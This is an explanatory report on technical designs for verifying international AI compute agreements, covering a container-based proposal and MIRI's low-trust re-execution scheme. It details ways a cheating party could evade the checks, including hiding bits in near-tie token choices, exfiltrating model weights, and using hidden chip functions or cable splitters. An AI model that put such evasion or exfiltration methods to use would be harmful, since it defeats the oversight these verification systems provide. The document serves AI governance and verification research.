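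Sensors can leak data too. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that a power meter taking 1,000 readings a second on one chip can reveal data from the model running on it, even under confidential computing. They would release only averages over many chips, or analyse the detailed readings in the neutral centre. Cameras, microphones and vibration sensors can show that nobody has opened a rack or brought in a new device, but not that a chip installed years ago isn't leaking data.

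People may be the easiest way to get data out. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and so can a "faulty" drive that a technician takes away for repair. Small drones could also carry devices in. Guards at the exits would have to search people and keep or destroy any part with memory. With these precautions, shielding can make stealing a large model slow and risky. It cannot rule out a short message, so the parties also need a way to limit the hidden computing that would produce one.

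### A container at an undisclosed location

Verifying military computers is harder because an army may be willing to prove what they do but not where they are. To address this, Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in a standard shipping container, an idea they call highly speculative.

Both sides first examine the hardware at the verification facility, seal the container and switch on its sensors. The Prover then moves it to a secret location. The container responds to regular coded challenges from the Verifier using keys stored in several devices. It also sends commitments and sensor readings. These signals pass through the Prover's network, which hides where they come from. To go undetected, a thief or a dishonest operator would have to break several keys at about the same time without interrupting the signals.

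The timing of those signals can reveal where the container is. A reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. The Prover can hide the location by delaying every reply by a random amount.

It is harder to stop the sensors from revealing a container's location. The Verifier could cause a small earth tremor or an electromagnetic pulse and check when each container registered it. Seismic waves travel at about 6 kilometres per second in rock, so a vibration sensor with a clock accurate to one second would give the distance to within roughly 6 kilometres. Three such events from different places would fix the position. If the sensor reported only once a minute, the uncertainty would grow to about 360 kilometres, though repeated tremors could narrow it again. Harack and colleagues suggest using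 shielding and less precise sensors, and analysing the data only with software that the Prover has read. Each of these measures also makes a real break-in somewhat harder to detect.

More ordinary clues may pose a greater risk of revealing a container's location. If a container stops communicating just as one district loses power, the Verifier learns which district to search. The proposal relies on containers being common and hard to tell apart, but one with eight NVL72 racks must shed nearly a megawatt of heat, which an infrared camera might detect. Satellites probably could not identify it by size alone, because it is far smaller than the sites they can reliably detect.

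Harack and colleagues suggest that a container silent for more than an agreed number of seconds should have to return for inspection. A short time limit would mean recalling containers after every network fault, while a long one would give the Prover time to open the container. In one hour of silence, 576 Blackwell chips could perform about 2 × 10^21 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of a 10^26-operation limit, so the missed computation matters less than the risk that someone changes the hardware and restores the signal. The time limit should therefore depend on how long a skilled team would need to get past the seals, which only practice attacks can establish.

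War would be the hardest test of the arrangement. An army that fears attack has good reason to stop transmitting, just when its rival would most want to know what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off chips that inspectors could not adequately verify. It would allow different methods for sites that matter to national security, but an army seems unlikely to switch off its computers in a crisis.

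Harack and colleagues propose a more realistic bargain, in which containers would only run finished models and all major development would take place in large data centres at known locations. A state that broke the agreement would put its development sites at risk of attack. Both sides could also expect some of their military computing to survive a first strike, so neither would gain as much by striking early. The army would also have less to prove. It might only have to disclose summary data, not every byte, to show that nobody was training a large model inside a container.

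### Repairing a sealed container

AI chips fail often, and each repair is a chance to tamper. Published records from three clusters give a rough idea of how often a 576-chip container would have failures.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the closest match in size, a cluster of 504 Blackwell chips with 17 failures in 55 days. It also cites Meta's Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected stops. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, gives a lower rate for a more recent job on about 32,000 chips. It reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78 per cent of them due to hardware. The last row below assumes eight chips per server.

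| Cluster | Interruptions per chip per year | Expected in a 576-chip container |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup, 504 chips | 0.22 | about 130 a year |
| Meta's Llama 3, 16,384 chips | 0.17 | about 100 a year |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 chips | 0.10 | about 60 a year |

Lablup's rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 events. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 75 to 205 a year.

Most of these interruptions would not require anyone to open the container. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which engineers fixed some failures by restarting the job on the same hardware. This worked for 23 per cent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of 256 chips. At those rates, between 27 and 77 of 100 interruptions a year would need more than a restart. An operator can deal with some of those remotely by resetting a chip or rebooting a server.

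IBM's experience suggests a similar range. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the supplier. If that rate is per server, a container with 72 eight-chip servers would have between 17 and 43 hardware failures a year. Twenty hands-on repairs a year is a reasonable central guess, with 10 and 50 as plausible extremes.

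The operator could install spares from the start and leave broken parts in place. Eight NVL72 racks contain 144 trays of four chips each. The table gives the number of spare trays needed for a 95 per cent chance that the spares last until the next visit, assuming that failures are independent and each disables one tray.

| Failures a year | Visit every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
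|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 trays (3%) | 9 (6%) | 15 (10%) |
| 20 | 9 (6%) | 15 (10%) | 28 (19%) |
| 50 | 19 (13%) | 33 (23%) | 62 (43%) |

In the middle row, enough spares for six months would cost around $3 million, compared with about $30 million for the container. Lablup kept 3 of its cluster's 63 servers in reserve (just under 5 per cent), but technicians could replace broken parts at any time.

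A container at a secret location would instead travel to the verification facility. If each trip took two weeks, the container would lose about 4 per cent of its computing for the year. With 20 failures a year, spares and trips together would take up about 22 per cent of capacity with four trips a year, 18 per cent with two and 23 per cent with one. Two trips a year is therefore about right, although each trip gives the other side a chance to follow the container back. Sending several containers at once and mixing up their destinations would make that harder.

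Supervised replacement is clearly better at a known site. One hundred thousand chips would need about 3,500 hands-on repairs a year, or roughly ten a day. If two inspectors spent half a day on each repair, ten inspectors on duty every day could cover the site. A few spare trays per rack would let repairs wait for a scheduled round. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use but too labour-intensive to scale easily, and it cannot provide continuous monitoring. Both limits matter less if inspectors come only for repairs and sensors monitor the rack between visits.

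Spares help only if the rest of the container keeps working. A failed pump or network switch can stop a whole rack, so those parts need backups too. The software also has to tolerate missing chips. For training on 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups, so that a failure stops one group while the others continue. A container used to answer questions can tolerate failures more easily, because losing a tray mostly means fewer answers per second.

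Some faults can look like cheating. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that had produced invalid numbers or silently corrupted data, and finding the cause sometimes took days. If such a server were in a sealed pod, its recorded results might not match a later re-run, and the Verifier would have to work out whether the Prover had lied or a chip had miscalculated. Running the same test job on the suspect server several times can help, because a faulty chip may give inconsistent answers. The parties would have to agree on that test in advance and leave the server sealed until both had seen the result.

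## Verification without mutually trusted chips: the MIRI design

The Oxford proposal would send a Prover's encrypted records to a neutral data centre. A design by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, would instead have them checked inside the Prover's own building. Each side would bring computers that it trusts, so neither would have to trust a chip supplied by the other.

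MIRI published Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* on 23 June 2026. It is a working draft (version 0.2) with questions for outside experts throughout. The goal is a system that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. It should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the AI hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

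Cankaya assumes that the Prover is a government working with all its domestic companies, and that the Verifier is an equally capable rival who would like to steal the Prover's models. But the design also assumes that a cheating Prover wants to stay hidden. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. To stay hidden, the Prover has to pass every check every time, so individual checks can be random and imperfect.

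### From the guarded building to the result

1. Guards and cameras record who enters the data centre and which equipment they touch. The Verifier's sensors listen for suspicious radio signals and sounds, but can send out only an alarm.
2. The Prover groups its AI chips into pods of a few hundred. Each pod can communicate with the outside only through a monitored link.
3. A tap on that link computes a commitment for each group of data packets and sends it to both sides. The tap runs no software and does not interpret the data. The Prover keeps the traffic.
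4. The Verifier picks commitments at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to an evaluation room in the same building.
5. The Prover supplies the matching data. Three small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party, each check the data and run the declared work again.
6. If the clusters agree, a short result leaves the room and both sides receive the same copy. When everything is in order, it contains only the list of commitments that the clusters checked.

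The design doesn't record traffic on the fast links inside a pod because they carry far more data, most of it blocks of numbers that mean little on their own. As with a single rack in the Oxford proposal, a large training run would be hard to hide in a pod, though the pod could still run smaller undeclared jobs.

Cankaya suggests an optional memory check to limit what a pod can store in secret. The Verifier fills the pod's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces. A pod with a hidden file would not have room for all the random data. It could fetch the missing pieces from another server, but that takes one or two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from its own memory. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours.

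Because the tap does not detect where a message begins or ends, its commitments divide files at arbitrary points. The Prover therefore writes a manifest that lists which job each run of commitments belongs to. The Verifier uses the manifest to choose complete jobs, and the evaluation room checks its labels against the data.

The Prover fails a check outright if the data are missing or don't match the commitment. If the clusters repeat the work and get a different answer, the declaration may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree with one another, nothing leaves the room and both sides investigate.

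A dishonest Verifier could exploit this by making its own cluster disagree on purpose. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit and proposes an agreed limit on faults. The leak could be somewhat larger, because choosing which of 1,000 checks to spoil conveys about ten bits.

### Small devices that control fast ones

Re-execution needs AI chips that nobody can fully inspect, so Cankaya divides each cluster into two parts. A fast machine, the executor, does the calculation. A small, simple device, the instructor, decides what the executor receives and compares its result with the Prover's claim.

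The instructor passes on the inputs but withholds the declared output, because a compromised executor could otherwise return that output without doing the work. The instructor's tasks, such as comparing strings and checking signatures, are simple enough that engineers can mathematically verify the logic of a device that performs them. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, an academic design in which a small device checks a processor's results before releasing them. Its prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

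The design uses seals and secret keys only as secondary safeguards, because a capable state might defeat either. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon build an enclosure that is certain to expose tampering by a highly capable state. Guards therefore watch the equipment, and a forged record would also have to pass a check in which the recorded computation is run again.

Both sides need to inspect only the simple physical parts that control where data can go, such as the glass splitters that copy light and the shielding. Cankaya would make the optical parts easy to swap, so that inspectors could take any of them to a laboratory with almost no notice.

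### Checking one answer

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot about Lake Geneva, and the reply includes the words "a large lake". The Prover declares that Model A produced the reply on an H100, in a batch of 12 requests that the chip processed together. It also declares the seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices.

The instructors first confirm that the question and reply match the commitments. They then give the executors the question, the model, the seed and the other settings. At each position in the reply, the model gives every possible token a score. The software adds to each score a random number derived from the seed, then picks the token with the highest total. The same seed always produces the same random numbers, so the repeated run should choose the same tokens, while a different model would soon choose different ones.

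An honest run can also differ, as these invented numbers show:

| | Total for "big" | Total for "large" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 2.100 + 0.300 = 2.400 | 2.060 + 0.345 = 2.405 | "large" |
| Repeated run | 2.104 + 0.300 = 2.404 | 2.057 + 0.345 = 2.402 | "big" |

The scores changed slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition matters. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down twice, but calculates 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size.

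One different token can change the rest of the reply. Verifiers can avoid this by giving the model the Prover's full reply and computing which token it would have chosen at each position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that reading a finished text this way is often three to five times faster than generating it. But this method shows the executor the text it is supposed to reproduce. The instructor could instead withhold a set of numbers from deep inside the model's calculation, which the executor can't copy from the text.

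### How much can a tolerance hide?

The Verifier could allow for rounding by accepting any token whose total is within, say, 0.01 of the highest. Both "big" and "large" would then pass, so the choice between them could carry one hidden bit. If *n* tokens pass at a position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *n* bits. The sum over all positions is the most hidden information a reply can carry.

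Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimated how much could leak from models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. Rounding allowed more than one token, usually two, at about 2 per cent of positions, so a 600-token reply could hide about 12 bits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that their check would limit the leak to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The check's false-alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract puts it below 1 per cent and the list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent.

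Tolerances do less harm when the aim is to detect the wrong model or settings. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched when both sides used the same seed. Their method could detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, that someone had compressed the model's numbers to 4 bits. It was weaker when they allowed for differences between types of chip. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version then failed to reliably detect a small increase in the randomness setting, although another way of combining the scores worked better.

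A cheat who works slowly is harder to catch. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a check that accumulates evidence over many replies. It gives more weight to a mismatch when the totals are far apart, because rounding rarely causes large differences. Against an attacker who did not know the seed, the check raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model, with no false alarms.

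In a treaty, however, the Prover runs the servers and would normally know the seed. It could limit its changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this attack too, and the last two columns show the results at the highest leak rate they tried:

| Model | Tokens that differ in honest runs | Honest replies with a mismatch | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 replies |
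|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |

The two models in which the attack was hardest to detect are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most leading models have this structure. Rounding may affect such models more by changing which parameters they use, but four models are too few to establish this. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried a simpler alarm based on the earlier work by Rinberg and colleagues, but it went off in at least 98 per cent of the honest test streams.

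In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day. At 600 tokens per reply, a leak of 0.03 bits per token would total about 38 gigabytes a day, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under four weeks. Monitoring more than 250 replies might expose an attack on that scale. But a 1,000-bit secret would fit in 56 replies, leaving little time to detect it.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* focuses on limiting this hidden capacity. The Prover must show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. A better prediction leaves less room for the results of undeclared work.

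### Reproducing every bit

The tolerance may be unnecessary for ordinary use of a finished model. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most rounding differences are repeatable. Unmodified software gave identical results every time, even on different physical chips, when the chip type, software, model and batch size were the same. The exceptions were operations in which parallel parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Of the models in the main tests, only Kimi-K2-Thinking had this problem with its standard software.

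The Prover therefore has to record the chip type, the exact model, the software versions and how it divided the work among chips, all of which rarely change. It also has to record the batch size, which changes constantly but takes only one number per step of the calculation.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on the attention layers of the small model Qwen3-4B, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate numbers. Checking 3,200 requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. Three server processors could do that at normal speed, or about 30 if imitating the rounding made the work ten times slower. Checking ten times as many, much longer requests would take several thousand processors.

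When results can be compared exactly, rounding can reveal a request that the Prover secretly added to a batch, because the larger batch often changes how the chip rounds the declared answers. This doesn't always work. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting how the models processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4 uses software that gives the same result whatever the batch size, which makes re-execution easier but removes this evidence.

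Recording only the batch size may not be enough either. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports tests on software that turns text into lists of numbers. With one 8-bit format, the results changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other texts in the batch. Ordinary 32-bit runs on a graphics chip differed by only about 10^−7 when the batch size changed. Cankaya found no effect from the content of neighbouring requests, but a Prover using such an 8-bit format would have to store whole batches.

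Software updates are another difficulty. Switching between two versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal numbers by 1 to 5 per cent. In the online discussion of Cankaya's draft, one commenter argued that the parties would need to freeze every component or retest the system after each update. Cankaya replied that the common programs for running models already give repeatable results. The commenter accepted this for finished models but not for training.

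### Repeating the work on a different chip

Suppose the data centre and the evaluation room both use the same model of chip, and its designer has built in a hidden function that alters the answer when a certain phrase appears. Both runs will be altered in the same way, so the results will match. Withholding the expected answer doesn't help, because the second chip makes the same change on its own.

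Baker and colleagues at RAND propose cross-checks for this problem, and Cankaya makes them part of the evaluation room. The three clusters would use hardware from different supply chains and share as little software as possible, so an attacker would have to corrupt all three in the same way.

Different chips also round differently, so comparing their results again requires a tolerance unless the parties can control or imitate the rounding. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that gets identical results on several Nvidia chips by fixing the order of operations and using 32-bit numbers, but those chips share a designer. The emulator offers more independence, because a Chinese Verifier could run it on a Chinese processor to check work done on American chips. If a hidden function altered an answer, the emulator would give the unaltered one and the mismatch would be obvious, but only if the Verifier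 had selected a job that triggered the function.

The emulator covers only Nvidia chips. Other researchers have measured how some AMD chips round numbers, but Huawei's chips would need the same work before the method could cover much of the chips China produces. As with the guarantee processor's checks, even a perfect match does not rule out undeclared work on the same chip.

### Training, at one site or several

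Training is much harder to repeat exactly. The software repeatedly works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust its parameters, and some common programs for this use the operations whose order is unpredictable. Repeatable alternatives exist, and DeepSeek prefers them because they make training more stable. However, Cankaya's experiments did not include training.

Each step also depends on all the earlier ones, so a Verifier can't repeat a step without a saved copy of the model from just before it. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 evenly spaced copies during a run of 10^26 operations. Repeating the work between two of them would take 1,000 H100s about three days. By comparison, a single H100 could repeat the 3,200 requests in the earlier example in under three hours. Saving copies more often would shorten each check but use more storage.

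Verifying training would also require changing the enclosure, because training uses more chips than a pod contains. The boundary would have to surround the whole training cluster, or the taps would have to sample its very fast internal links. In the discussion, Cankaya recommends starting with finished models and auditing models after training until training checks are ready. Those audits may reveal what a model can do, but they are weak evidence of how much computation went into it.

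One commenter asked whether the design would rule out training across several data centres. Cankaya expects future sites to be large enough that this will be mostly unnecessary. If a developer insisted on it, each site would be a separate island, and the Verifier would randomly sample the optical links between them. This answer is less reassuring if methods for spreading a training run continue to improve, as Scher and Thiergart expect.

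Storage may not be the main obstacle. If two sites exchanged one 2-byte number for each of a trillion parameters, each exchange would carry 2 terabytes in each direction. Storing 100,000 such exchanges would cost about €3.6 million per direction at the drive price used earlier.

Securing the cable is harder. The commenter suggested requiring the commitments for data leaving one site to match those for data arriving at the other. This would reveal changes made in transit, but not a splitter that sent a copy to a third, undeclared site. Encryption would not stop that site from reading the copy, because the Prover would have the keys. The parties would have to guard the whole cable or find some other way to rule out a secret copy.

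### Undeclared sites, guards and false alarms

Another commenter pointed out that the design fails if a government and its companies can build data centres the Verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agrees and leaves the problem outside the design, calling it more political than technical. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report gives chip tracking as its first goal and includes in-person inspection as a low-tech method.

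The need for physical security limits how quickly the system could spread. Staffing one guard post day and night takes about five people. With two posts for each side, a site would need 20 guards, and the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks would need about 1,700. Their wages would be small compared with the cost of the chips, but each side would have to find people who could resist bribery and pressure for years.

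Cankaya thinks jammers and filters on the power lines could realistically keep hidden signals around the AI servers below a few kilobits per second. That is far too slow to steal a large model but fast enough to send a short message. The evaluation room needs much stricter protection because the Verifier's own computers would be reading the Prover's models there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might contain only three racks, which makes strict guarding more practical, but every site would need such a room unless the Prover agreed to send its data to a shared one.

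Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result and reveal nothing else about the data, could eventually replace the room. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 chips in a 200,000-chip data centre could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the Verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the work was false. But zkLLM uses whole-number arithmetic, so its results do not exactly match those of an ordinary AI chip. Nobody has yet combined such proofs with an exact imitation of the chip's rounding.

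Commenters also worried about false alarms. Checking that a permitted model produced an answer is a mechanical comparison, but deciding whether the answer helped with a forbidden task takes judgement. Cankaya would have AI programs called inspector agents make that judgement. If these agents screened a million jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, inspectors would face 100 false alarms every day. As with tamper alarms, cheating could go unnoticed among them. Cankaya recognises that the parties need an agreed way to tell cheating from technical faults, but the draft does not provide one. The system is therefore more convincing for rules about which models may run than for rules about what people do with them.

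### What engineers have built

Nobody has built or attacked the complete system. Its parts are at very different stages:

| Part | Tried so far | Still untested or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact re-execution | Emulator for Qwen3-4B and four Nvidia chips | Leading models, training and other makers' chips |
| Tap with mutual checking | Software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues | Working hardware under attack |
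| Removing hidden messages from network traffic | A reprogrammed commercial switch | A version in simple, fixed circuits |
| Copying light from the fastest links | Engineering assessments | Reliable operation at full speed in a data centre |
| Memory check | Early experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design | Telling one server's memory from its neighbour's over a network |
| Evaluation room | Separate precedents for some parts | The three clusters working together |

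Cankaya considers the device for removing hidden messages one of the parts most ready for engineers to start on. Joining the parts may be harder than building them. Cankaya has not settled how to install each side's devices securely or how to power them. It is also unclear how an alarm could reliably reach the Verifier when the devices disagree, since the Prover controls the building and has the most to gain from blocking the alarm.
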